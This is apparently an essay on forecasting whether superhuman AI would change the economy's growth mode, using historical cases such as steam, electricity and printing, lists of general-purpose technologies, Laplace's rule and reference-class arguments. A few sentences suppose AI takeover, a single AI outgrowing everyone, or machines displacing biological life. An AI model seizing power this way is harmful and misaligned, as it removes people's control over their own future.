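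After the Black Death and later plagues halved England's population, it took about 180 years, until 1630, to double back to its old level. At the farming era's usual pace, doubling would have taken about 900 years.

During this recovery, in 1550, the population was growing about five times as fast as the farming world normally did, but the growth depended on land that the plague had emptied. By the time people had refilled that land, the high wages that followed the plague had gone and the population had doubled only once. Someone in 1550 who judged only by the size of the speed-up would have counted the recovery as a transition to a new growth mode, which is one reason to require three doublings.

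### Steam engines and computers

A technology can also grow very fast for decades without much effect on overall growth, because it is too small a part of the economy. Steam power, a symbol of the Industrial Revolution, is the classic example. Britain had about 5,000 horsepower of steam in 1760, 160,000 in 1830 and 9.7 million in 1907. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker. A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy and prompts many further inventions.

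Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. For steam, the calculation has two parts:

contribution = (steam capital's share of national income × growth of that capital per worker) + gains from making steam power cheaper

Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from the engines was only about 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two shows that steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Total British output was growing by about 1.7% a year at the time.

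Early steam engines were too expensive to run for most purposes. In 1830 waterwheels still supplied as much power as steam engines, which made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. James Watt's engine needed less than half as much coal per horsepower as earlier engines. Later high-pressure engines cut that amount by more than half, but textile mills could not use them profitably until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

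The table sets Crafts's estimates for steam beside figures for American computing, which he took from work by the economists Oliner and Sichel.

| Technology | Period | Share of income earned by its capital | Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 1.1% | 0.20 |
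| | 1850–1870 | 3.3% | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 4.9% | 0.21 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 3.3% | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 5.3% | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 6.3% | 1.79 |

*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) emphasises that steam contributed most to British growth between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's invention. In those years steam accounted for roughly a sixth of the growth in output and perhaps a third of the growth in output per worker. Railways supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution. That is a lot for one technology, but most of the growth came from other sources.

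These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains when cheap power allowed factories to cluster in cities. Crafts thought such benefits were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would raise steam's contribution but make its timing look even later. Growth accounting also can't show how Britain would have grown without steam, because some of the money spent on engines and railways would have gone into other investments, some of them productive.

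The economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the Solow paradox. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, found that computing's contribution to growth was already large before 1995 by the standards of earlier technologies. Between 1974 and 1990 computing contributed 0.68 percentage points a year, half of all growth in American output per worker, compared with steam's peak of 0.38. By Crafts's rough estimate, a little under 0.2 points of that gap, more than half, comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

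Growth in American output per worker then rose from about 1.4% a year in 1974–1990 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. Computing accounts for the whole increase, since everything else contributed about 0.65 points a year in both periods. Few technologies have such a clear effect on a national growth rate. Even so, the increase fell just short of a doubling, it happened in one country, and growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

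The effect was not larger because the computer industry was a small part of the economy. In the late 1990s, American makers of computing and telecoms equipment produced about 2.5% of output and added 0.77 percentage points to annual growth through improvements in their own productivity. This implies that their productivity grew by about 30% a year, a rate that would have met the definition of explosive growth if the whole economy had grown that fast. The industry's share of output had risen only modestly from 1.4% in 1974–1990, because its prices fell nearly as fast as the volume of its products rose.

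A technology with a small share of the economy can still become important, because real transitions also start small. Hanson pointed out that farming populations seem to have grown steadily for several thousand years before farming became the larger part of the world economy, around 5000 BC. The important question is whether the new activity keeps growing at its own pace when it is no longer small.

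Hanson tentatively suggested that science was the fast-growing activity that raised the growth rate of the whole economy in the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. World product later came to double about every 15 years too, but he considered this coincidence only weak evidence. When he wrote in 2000, computer hardware had doubled every year or two for decades, and the world economy has not come to grow at that rate. To speed up growth, AI would have to take over more of the slow-growing parts of the economy than computers have.

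### Electricity and the inventions that sustain growth

At 3% growth, world product rises by 20% about every six years. Much of this growth comes from inventions that people at the time called revolutionary. An economy therefore needs a series of major inventions just to keep its growth rate constant, and each new one may only replace the gains from an older one whose benefits are running out. Quadrupling the rate to 12% a year would require a 20% gain about every year and a half.

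Electricity fits this description well. The economic historian Paul David found that it gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. One reason for the delay is that factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned the factory. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, described the resulting surge in the early twentieth century as one of a recurring series of long swings, and noted that it followed a "productivity pause" of about three decades.

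A common theory explains these swings by the life cycle of general-purpose technologies. A new one adds little to growth at first, then a great deal, and then less as people run out of new uses for it. If the next technology is not ready by then, growth slows for a while. Some economists explained a slowdown in late nineteenth-century Britain as a gap between steam and electricity. But Crafts found that steam's declining contribution could explain very little of such a slowdown, and statistical tests cast doubt on whether overall British productivity growth had slowed much.

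Over a longer period the swings roughly cancel out. Coefficient Giving observes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900, a period that includes most of the spread of electricity as well as cars, antibiotics and computers. Electricity may still have made an enormous difference, because growth might have fallen to 2% or lower without it, though nobody can observe that alternative history. The test for a transition compares growth before and after an event, so an invention that only prevents a slowdown does not qualify, however valuable it is. AI could likewise supply most of the world's growth in future decades without making that growth any faster.

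### Conquests and world wars

Some of the best-known events in history mainly changed who held power and wealth. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) compared several hundred European cities and found that political capitals grew far more than otherwise similar cities in the sixteenth century. By 1600, being a capital had made a city about 2.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been. But deaths outnumbered births in the cities of this period, so capitals could grow only by drawing people from the countryside and other towns. Prague declined when it ceased to be a capital and the authorities reimposed serfdom.

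The European conquest of the Americas moved wealth on a much larger scale. Nunn and Qian report that economic historians traditionally saw no significant effect of the resulting trade on Old World living standards until the early nineteenth century. More recent research has found that Britain and other Atlantic trading nations pulled ahead of the rest of Europe from the sixteenth century onwards. Both findings could be right, since a few countries can gain a lot relative to their neighbours while the world gains little. Some of the wealth also came at other people's expense, as when the slave trade depopulated parts of Africa. The conquest did raise the world's total wealth in some ways, such as by bringing the potato to the Old World.

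Wars destroy output as well as moving it around. Leiden, in the Netherlands, lost a third of its population when Spanish forces besieged it in the 1570s, and the Thirty Years War emptied some of Germany's most prosperous cities. Such destruction is a downward level effect. If a war destroyed a tenth of world output, the world would need about three and a half years to recover at 3% growth. Countries that rebuild can grow faster until they catch up, much as England's population did after the plague. West Germany and Japan grew very quickly after 1945 and later slowed.

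The two world wars left no lasting break in the growth of world product. By Hanson's figures, world product grew about 37-fold over the twentieth century, an average of 3.7% a year, with deep slumps and fast recoveries along the way. The wars may have influenced later growth in ways that are hard to isolate, for example by changing governments and trade, or by bringing forward inventions such as the electronic computer. But none of these effects was large enough to move the world economy to a much faster or slower growth rate.

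### The printing press

The printing press is a harder case because historians and economists judge it differently. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Historians have called printing one of the most revolutionary inventions ever made, but economists have found no trace of it in figures for productivity or income per person. The economic historian Gregory Clark called its overall effect "unmeasurably small."

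Dittmar looked for an effect in cities instead. Cities with printing presses by 1500 grew 20 percentage points more, on average, than other cities over the next century. By 1800, this lead had shrunk to 7 points. The simple comparison understates the effect, though, because printers preferred large cities, which tended to grow slowly. Among similar cities, those with early presses were about 21% larger by 1600 than they would have been without them, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. Over half of the gain came in the first century, as one would expect if printing mainly had a level effect that faded out slowly.

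Dittmar gave two reasons to doubt that printers had simply chosen cities that were about to prosper. First, the cities with early presses had not grown significantly faster than others in the century before 1500. Second, he again found a large effect when he used only the differences in adoption that came from distance to Mainz. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to make the type, and printing spread as printers left to set up elsewhere. Cities nearer Mainz were therefore more likely to have a press by 1500, whatever their economic prospects.

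Most of the gain was in port cities. Printers there could sell arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping manuals to merchants, who used them to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. In other cities, the gain was small and might have been due to chance.

Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for 18% of all city growth in the sixteenth century. This assumes that cities with presses did not draw people away from cities without them, which is a significant assumption because cities grew by migration. Most Europeans lived in the countryside, so even a large benefit to cities could have been too small to show up in national income. His results are therefore compatible with Clark's, and with the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that printing was one of the most important inventions for spreading knowledge but had a small aggregate effect.

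Printing may still have helped to cause the Industrial Revolution. Cheap books made it easier for inventors to learn what others knew, and the scientific journals in Hanson's account could not have spread without presses. But any effect on growth was long delayed. Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth in England before 1600, 150 years after Gutenberg, and a clear acceleration only around 1810.

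The example shows that when we count past events that changed the growth rate, we have to specify how soon after each event the change must come. If the limit is a few decades, printing clearly doesn't count. With no limit, printing might count for having contributed to industrialization, but so might universities, mechanical clocks, ocean navigation and many other developments before 1800. Counting each of them would give dozens of transitions, while the growth data show one.

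### Importance and growth

An event can matter enormously without changing the growth mode, which is only one long-run measure. The Black Death was a catastrophe for the people who lived through it, even though England's population and wages eventually returned to their old levels. On almost any moral view, the slave trade and the world wars are among the most important events in history. Printing helped spread the Reformation, which led to more than a century of religious wars.

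Other long-run measures show a similar pattern. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser (2017) gathered rough estimates of six measures of human welfare and power over the past few thousand years: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and political freedom. On his chart, conditions remained poor by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, then most of the measures improved dramatically within a century or two. Muehlhauser published the work as a personal project while employed at Open Philanthropy and described its conclusions as his own guesses.

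His chart is better evidence that the Industrial Revolution mattered than that nothing else did. Estimates for the distant past are sparse, so a disaster that lasted a few decades may fall between two of them. If the vertical axis fits the rise in incomes since 1800, a 20% gain in the Middle Ages will look like a flat line. And a conquest in which one people gained what another lost would not change the world average.

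The same distinction applies to the 2008 dispute. A takeover by an AI in somebody's basement would resemble a conquest, which can be disastrous whether or not the economy grows faster afterwards. A low base rate for growth-mode transitions therefore lowers the probability that AI will greatly speed up economic growth, but not the probability of such a takeover.

### Were farming and industry events at all?

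Another objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the potato and the steam engine were particular things that people adopted at particular times, while farming and industry are names for changes that took centuries or longer and had many causes. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, argues that most discussions of the Industrial Revolution focus too narrowly on a few highlights such as steam and coal, and overlook broader trends that began earlier. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a very crude analysis in which the Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the earlier trend, but AI Impacts stressed that it had not investigated the matter and had no considered view.

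The evidence on steam supports at least part of this objection. British output growth rose fourfold, from about 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 2.4% in 1831–1873. Steam, the most famous invention of the period, explains only a small part of the increase, and Crafts concluded that it would be a mistake to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam. Growth accounting divides growth among many sources, so it will rarely attribute a transition to any one of them, even when together they produced one.

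This makes it doubtful that any single invention has ever changed the growth mode. If AI is a single invention like the steam engine or the electric motor, the record is even less favourable to a transition than the examples of farming and industry suggest. But "AI" could turn out to be a name like "industry", covering thousands of separate inventions and new ways of organising work over several decades. A forecaster would then need to know how often changes that broad, rather than single inventions, have raised the growth rate. There have been far fewer such broad changes, so the answer would depend heavily on which ones the forecaster counts.

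## Turning the record into a base rate

To get a base rate from this record, a forecaster needs a list of past events and a count of those that changed the growth mode. Anyone who writes the list with AI in mind can get almost any answer by choosing what goes on it, so it is safer to use a list that other people made for another purpose.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005) argued in *Economic Transformations* that a series of technological revolutions drove the West's growth over the last 10,000 years, and they listed 24 general-purpose technologies from that time. *Position* (2023), a paper on common claims about language models, gives their four criteria for a general-purpose technology. It must be a single, recognisable technology, come into wide use across the economy, have many different uses, and create many spillover effects.

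| Period | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Factory system, steam engine, railways, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
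| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

The list has no entry for farming or industry as such, so a forecaster has to choose entries to represent them. If the domestication of plants represents farming and the factory system represents industry, then two of the 24 technologies, or 8%, changed the growth mode.

A broader list would include events of every kind. A historian who picked the 100 most important events since farming began might add the Black Death, the conquest of the Americas, the Reformation and the world wars. If none of the additions changed the growth mode, the rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. Hanson wrote of thousands of large changes in the world economy. If the list had 2,000, the rate would be 0.1%.

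With so few hits, one more or one fewer would change these shares a great deal. Laplace's rule of succession makes the estimate less fragile by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

probability = (hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that, before we look at any cases, every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. For the 24 technologies, it gives a base rate of 3/26, or 11.5%. On the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 3% and 23%.

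Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that some scholars accept many general purpose technologies, while others accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, less certainly, computing. If we let steam represent the industrial transition, one of these three started a faster mode of growth.

| List | Hits | Cases | Share | Laplace's rule |
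|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and computing | 1 | 3 | 33% | 40% |
| General-purpose technologies | 2 | 24 | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Major events of all kinds | 2 | 100 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Large changes in the world economy | 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The rate falls as the list gets longer because farming and industry are important enough to appear on nearly any list that covers their periods, while almost every other event added did not start a faster mode of growth. The length of the list depends on how important an event must be to count. AI that surpassed humans in general ability would rank high by most standards, which favours the shorter lists, but choosing a list still requires a judgement about AI that can't be derived from the count.

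Researchers also disagree about whether today's AI belongs among the 24. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI already meets the usual conditions because it applies across industries, keeps improving and prompts other innovations. *Position* argued that language models are not a single generic technology and were not yet widely used in different domains. The second objection is weaker for AI that could do most kinds of work.

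### Several entries for one transition

Choosing one entry to stand for each transition is arbitrary. Early farmers domesticated animals as well as plants, and the factory system, steam engine, railways and iron steamship all played some part in industrialisation. Counting all of these as hits gives 6 of 24 entries, or 25%.

The count could also be lower than two. According to Mokyr's (2006) review of *Economic Transformations*, the book itself denies that general-purpose technologies drove the Industrial Revolution. That leaves farming as the only hit, and the radiocarbon evidence from Wyoming and Colorado casts doubt on it too. If neither counts, the plain share is zero, which would mean that no technology could ever change the growth mode. Laplace's rule gives 3.8% instead.

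Another approach is to merge related entries before counting. Merging only the hits would be unfair, so the misses should be merged too. Smelting, bronze and iron can form one group, and so can the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. Mass production goes with lean production, and the computer with the internet. With one group for farming and one for industry, this reduces the 24 entries to 14.

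| Way of counting | Hits | Cases | Share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology caused a transition | 0 | 24 | 0% | 3.8% |
| Only farming counts | 1 | 24 | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| One entry for each transition | 2 | 24 | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Related entries merged | 2 | 14 | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| Every entry that took part | 6 | 24 | 25% | 26.9% |

The 25% figure overstates the evidence, because growth changed mode twice, not six times. But 8% may be too low for a technology as broad as AI. If the term "AI" turns out to cover as much as "industry" does, the 14% rate from the merged count is a better match.

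Efflorescences, historians' term for periods when a whole economy flourished for a time, might be an even closer match in breadth. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the Industrial Revolution differs from the others because people commonly see it as the start of self-sustaining growth. A forecaster could count it as one hit among all the efflorescences in history, but would first have to decide how long and how widespread a period of growth must be to qualify.

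### Hindsight, vague entries and dependent events

Historians choose which technologies to list after seeing how they turned out. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, point out that a general-purpose technology tends to look specialised at first. Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify as one in 1950 but clearly did by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential, but they are not on the list because nobody has made them efficient enough for wide use. Leaving out such failures makes the rate too high for someone judging a new technology by its promise. The error is smaller here because the question already assumes that people have built AI that surpasses humans.

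Successful technologies that caused little disruption are a bigger omission. The laser, with uses from astronomy to shops and hospitals, meets the criteria of Bekar and colleagues for a general-purpose technology, but it is missing from the 2005 list. It fitted easily into the existing economy and did not disrupt it as a whole. Adding the laser alone would hardly change the rate, but adding 20 similar technologies would cut it from 8% to under 5%.

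Some economists make this problem worse by including a lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition of a general-purpose technology. A list based on that definition leaves out many of the misses. Bekar and colleagues instead define these technologies by their technical features, which leaves open how each one affected growth. It is too early to tell for the newest entries, which are the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Without them, the count is 2 of 21, or 9.5%.

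Vague entries also make the rate uncertain, because splitting or dropping one changes it. Mokyr asked why the list has ships but not screws, since almost every machine needs screws, and doubted whether "factory production" is a technique. Bekar and colleagues reply that every classification has borderline cases, and that economists still find it useful to distinguish monopolies from competitive industries. That is a fair defence of the concept, but a forecaster who divides by the number of entries needs a more precise list than an economist studying how technologies interact.

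Researchers disagree even about the criteria. Bekar and colleagues require that a technology have no close substitutes, but Cave and colleagues object that nearly every technology has some. In the 1930s, for instance, gas and electricity companies competed for the household market.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the entries are independent, but electricity made the computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. Carlaw and Lipsey, in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, modeled an economy in which several such technologies are in use at once and complement each other. In their simulation, a new one arrives about every 35 years and takes 130 years to complete 90% of its spread. Output grows by 1.9% a year over the long run, with large fluctuations, and no single technology determines its path.

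Carlaw and Lipsey chose their settings to produce realistic growth, so their simulation can't show how often a technology changes the growth mode. It does illustrate why 24 connected technologies provide less evidence than 24 separate experiments would. If the state of the economy decides whether any new technology can speed up growth, then the wheel, writing, bronze and iron were in effect one long test of the same farming economy. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the 3% to 23% range.

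### A chance per doubling

A forecaster can avoid lists of events altogether by asking how much growth usually happens before the growth mode changes. In Hanson's model, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings of output and farming 7.6, an average of 8.25. Suppose that each doubling brings the same chance of a transition. The probability of at least one transition within the next x doublings is then:

P = 1 − exp(−x / 8.25)

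At 3% growth, world product will double about 3.2 times between 2026 and 2100, so the formula gives 32%.

This is too high because it ignores the industrial era, in which world product has doubled about ten times without another transition. If we include those doublings, the record is two transitions in about 26.5 doublings, or one in every 13.25, and the probability of a transition by 2100 falls to 21%. Hanson inferred from similar figures that a transition was perhaps overdue. That inference holds only if growth modes have a typical length, so that the chance of a transition rises as a mode gets older. If the chance per doubling is constant, a transition can't be overdue, and a long wait is evidence that the chance is low.

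The choice of unit matters even more. If the chance of a transition is constant per year, two transitions in two million years imply a probability of less than 0.01% that another will occur by 2100. If the record starts in 10,000 BC, the same method gives about 1.2%. The case for counting doublings of the economy instead of years is that a larger economy has more people trying more things each year, and so more opportunities for a transition. The hunting and farming eras were also far closer in length when measured in doublings than in years, although this apparent regularity consists of only two numbers that happen to be close. A practical advantage of counting doublings is that if Hanson's estimate of the earliest population is wrong by a factor of two, the count changes by only one.

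### Erdil's waiting-time model

Ege Erdil treated these uncertainties more formally in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a 2022 essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. He assumed that the number of doublings in a mode follows an exponential distribution, which means a constant chance per doubling, but he treated the size of that chance as unknown. He began with a standard prior that favours no particular scale for it. He then updated on 8.9 doublings for hunting, 7.5 for farming and at least 10 so far for industry. Erdil found the results by simulation, but they also follow from a short formula:

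P = 1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

Here 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed, and the exponent is the number of completed modes. The formula gives a probability of 14% for two more doublings, which matches Erdil's simulation, and 20% for the 3.2 doublings expected by 2100. The probability reaches 50% after about 11 doublings, or roughly 250 years at 3% growth. Erdil also gave a simpler estimate of 10% per doubling, under which the probability reaches 50% after about seven doublings.

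Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which makes extremely long modes much more likely. This version gives only about a 7% chance of a new mode by 2100, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until after about 175 doublings. Erdil preferred the exponential version because that many doublings may be physically impossible. They would make the economy more than 10⁵² times its present size. This is a sensible reason to reject the extreme forecasts, but it comes from physics rather than the historical record. We can't tell from the two completed modes which distribution is right, and the choice changes the probability by a factor of almost three.

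Erdil used the model to work out how strong the evidence about AI would have to be to raise the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 50%. A 14% chance means odds of about 1 to 6, so the evidence would have to be about six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were not. With the Pareto version, the factor is about 20. In 2022, Erdil thought the evidence from AI came nowhere near a factor of six.

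He did not count steady growth as evidence against a transition later in the century, because he judged that people in the two past cases could have seen the change coming less than half of the economy's doubling time ahead. Today that would be less than a decade.

### Can two cases support a forecast?

Holtz, a reader of the essay, objected to the whole approach. Holtz argued that two changes in all of human history might have little to do with each other, and saw no reason to expect a series of such changes to follow a simple formula with a few parameters. Holtz also thought that the term "phase shifts" suggested a common mechanism that nobody had shown, and proposed the more neutral word "periods".

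Erdil agreed that his essay did not contain enough evidence to justify the word "phase". But he replied that forecasters can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so they need some model, and he knew of none better than his. The only fact he had used about the past modes was how many doublings each took. After Christiano showed him figures for English growth before the Industrial Revolution, Erdil also accepted that they were evidence for smoother acceleration and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

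Holtz's objection rules out treating the model as a law. It is weaker against using the model as a rough starting point, because the prior already allows for a wide range of rates. But the calculation assumes that hunting, farming and industry are three examples of the same kind of thing. If they are not, the true uncertainty is greater than the calculated percentages suggest.

The ignorance perspective in Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving does not need such an assumption. Davidson compared two ways of extending the record. In what he called the standard story, income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and will keep growing at a similar pace or more slowly. In the explosive growth story, the growth rate of world product keeps rising. That rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another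 tenfold rise might take only decades.

Before considering any theory of growth, Davidson gave some weight to both the standard story and the explosive one. He trusted the standard story more for the near future, because its data are recent and better, and gave more weight to the explosive story over longer periods. At that stage he concluded that nobody should confidently expect explosive growth by 2100 or confidently rule it out.

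Davidson also argued that 120 years of steady growth are too few to exclude a future speed-up. If we treat each year as a separate trial, Laplace's rule gives a 38% chance (74/195) of at least one speed-up in the next 74 years. The rule adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. Adding half of each instead, which statisticians also consider reasonable, lowers the chance to 21%. The estimate depends so much on this starting assumption that we can conclude very little from the steady years.

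He contrasted this attitude with a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. The curves that best fitted their answers implied a chance of explosive growth far below 1%. However, the organisers had not asked about outcomes the experts thought less than 10% likely, and had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000. That period contains no transitions, so a forecast that extends its trend will not include one.

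### Two rates for two questions

The rate per event is the estimated chance that AI that surpasses humans, once it exists, will change the growth mode. The rate per doubling is the estimated chance of a transition from any cause by a certain date, whether or not anyone builds such AI. These are different probabilities, so a forecaster can accept both 8% for the first and 20% for the second.

A low rate per event can produce a much higher probability by a given date. Twelve of the 24 technologies on the list, from railways to nanotechnology, appeared during the industrial era's ten doublings. At the same pace, about four more will appear by 2100. If each has an 8% chance of changing the growth mode, the chance that at least one will is about 28%. None of the earlier twelve has changed the growth mode yet, which is a reason to think 28% is too high.

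To turn the rate per doubling into a forecast about AI, we also need to estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if a transition happens. Erdil put this at 65% for a transition in the next hundred years or so, because he could see no other technology that could plausibly take over the whole economy. He went no higher because the cause may be impossible to foresee, as industry was in 1400. A 20% chance of a transition by 2100, multiplied by 65%, gives a 13% chance that AI will cause one by then.

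The other estimate is how likely people are to build superhuman AI by 2100. Assuming only such AI could cause the transition, the probability of a transition if the AI arrives is 13% divided by the probability that it arrives. That comes to 16% if the chance of arrival is 80%, and 26% if it is 50%. Both are higher than the 8% from the list of technologies, but they rely on Erdil's judgement about what makes AI special, which the count of doublings can't provide.

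## When a special case may depart from the base rate

The 8% rate comes from classing AI with 24 general-purpose technologies. AI also belongs to other classes, each with its own rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the example of an insurer who wants to know the probability that a customer called Alice will die within a year. Nobody else is identical to Alice, so the insurer has to count people who differ from her. It could match them by age, weight or medical history, and each choice gives a different death rate.

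The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. If the insurer has good records on women of Alice's age with her illness, those records are a better guide than records on women in general. But this rule doesn't help when a case belongs to two classes that only partly overlap and there are no statistics for the overlap.

Roth and Tolbert describe a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, of whom only 10 paid. Ten attendees were former Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three attendees were Canadian, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the scouts, and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule eliminates the first answer but doesn't determine which of the other two to use.

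These numbers settle Alfred's case, although Roth and Tolbert treat it as undecided. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make 11 people if nobody were both. Only 10 people paid, so one of them must have been both, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the question would still be open. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues more generally that we can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion about the overlap of two classes from their rates, whereas most philosophers have followed Reichenbach in thinking that we can infer nothing about it.

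Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects the definition of probability as a frequency and versions of its main rivals, including probability as a degree of belief. He thought part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional. Alfred then has one probability of having paid given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two don't conflict. But Hájek conceded that we still need to know which one to act on.

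The narrowest class for AI is AI that surpasses humans, which has no past members. The table shows how the estimate from Laplace's rule changes as we narrow the list of 24 technologies towards that class. The four information technologies are writing, printing, the computer and the internet.

| Class | Transitions | Cases | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 general-purpose technologies | 2 | 24 | 11.5% |
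| Those of the industrial era | 0 | 12 | 7.1% |
| Information technologies | 0 | 4 | 16.7% |
| Information technologies of the industrial era | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| AI that surpasses humans | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Across the four narrower classes, the estimate rises from 7.1% to 50% even though none of them contains a transition, because the rule's imaginary hit and miss count for more as the number of real cases falls. The 50% in the last row is just the rule's starting assumption. Reichenbach required reliable statistics, so we can narrow the class only to 24 cases, or perhaps 12.

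Roth and Tolbert showed that the problem becomes easier for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks, and the models disagree about a large group. The hospital can treat that group as a class of its own and count how many return, which will show that at least one model is wrong. This check needs many cases, so nobody can run it on a single patient or on the first arrival of superhuman AI.

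### Rival classes for superhuman AI

One commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* suggested genetic takeovers, in which a new carrier of heritable information replaces an old one, as an alternative to Hanson's class of growth-mode transitions and the larger class of major events. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith introduced the term for his theory that the first living things stored information in minerals, before DNA took over. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines that could carry on human culture without human genes. The commenter thought that farming and industry were a poor guide to AI, because they had competed with other ideas about how to live, while AI would compete with human brains.

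Hanson replied that a forecaster should collect as much relevant data as possible and then use statistics to find out which of it can be ignored, rather than begin by choosing the right data. This is good advice when there is plenty of data. But four transitions and a disputed theory about the origin of life are too little data to settle, by any statistical method, which of them to ignore.

The blogger taw classed the singularity with failed beliefs in a coming new world. Yudkowsky grouped it with the origin of life and the origin of design by humans, as large changes in how the world produces complex, well-adapted things, a process he called optimisation.

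In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the view that AI is unlikely to go from roughly human level to something far beyond it within a few years or less. He introduced that view by writing that the base rate for a change of that speed and size is zero, because it has no "precedent outside myth and religion."

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for superhuman AI |
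|---|---|---|
| Major historical events | Dozens to thousands, with two transitions | A transition is unlikely (0.1% to 8%) |
| Growth-mode transitions | Farming, industry and perhaps two earlier ones | The economy doubles every week to month |
| Beliefs in a coming new world | Very many, all false according to taw | No new world |
| Genetic takeovers | Perhaps minerals to DNA | Machines displace biological life |
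| Large changes in how optimisation is done | The origin of life and of human design | Enormous change |
| Takeoffs as fast as Bostrom considered | None | No such takeoff |

We can't use several of these classes to estimate how likely a transition is if people build superhuman AI. The class of growth-mode transitions includes only cases where a transition happened, so we can use it only to estimate how fast one might be. taw's class consists of predictions. Their failures are a reason to doubt people who say that superhuman AI is coming, but here we assume that it has already arrived. A base rate of zero for growth at unprecedented speed would have misled a forecaster in 1700, when no economy had ever kept doubling every 20 years for generations.

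The genetic and optimisation classes have a different weakness, which is that each has at most two or three members, all chosen by their proposers because something enormous followed. To estimate a base rate, we would also need to know how many changes of the same kind had small effects, and neither class lists these misses. Of the six classes, only the class of major events fits the question and includes both hits and misses.

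### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky pointed out in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that when each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own, only the event itself can settle the argument. People will compare the outcome to the origin of life if a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, to the start of farming if the whole economy speeds up, and to a failed prophecy if nothing happens.

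Yudkowsky also suspected that people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe. In the comments, he and Hanson argued about how aliens would treat us. Hanson thought the obvious class was past contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead note that contact has become more peaceful as technology has advanced, and so predict extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson used the same reasoning to predict that AIs would trade with us. Choosing between an average and a trend can affect a forecast as much as choosing the class.

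Yudkowsky compared predicting a student's next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many similar ones. Farming, industry and self-improving AI aren't obviously similar enough to treat this way. For such cases, he recommended thinking about causes and drawing only loose conclusions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. His critics fairly asked for evidence that such reasoning beats chance, since he had no record of long-range forecasts comparable to the record of students' essays.

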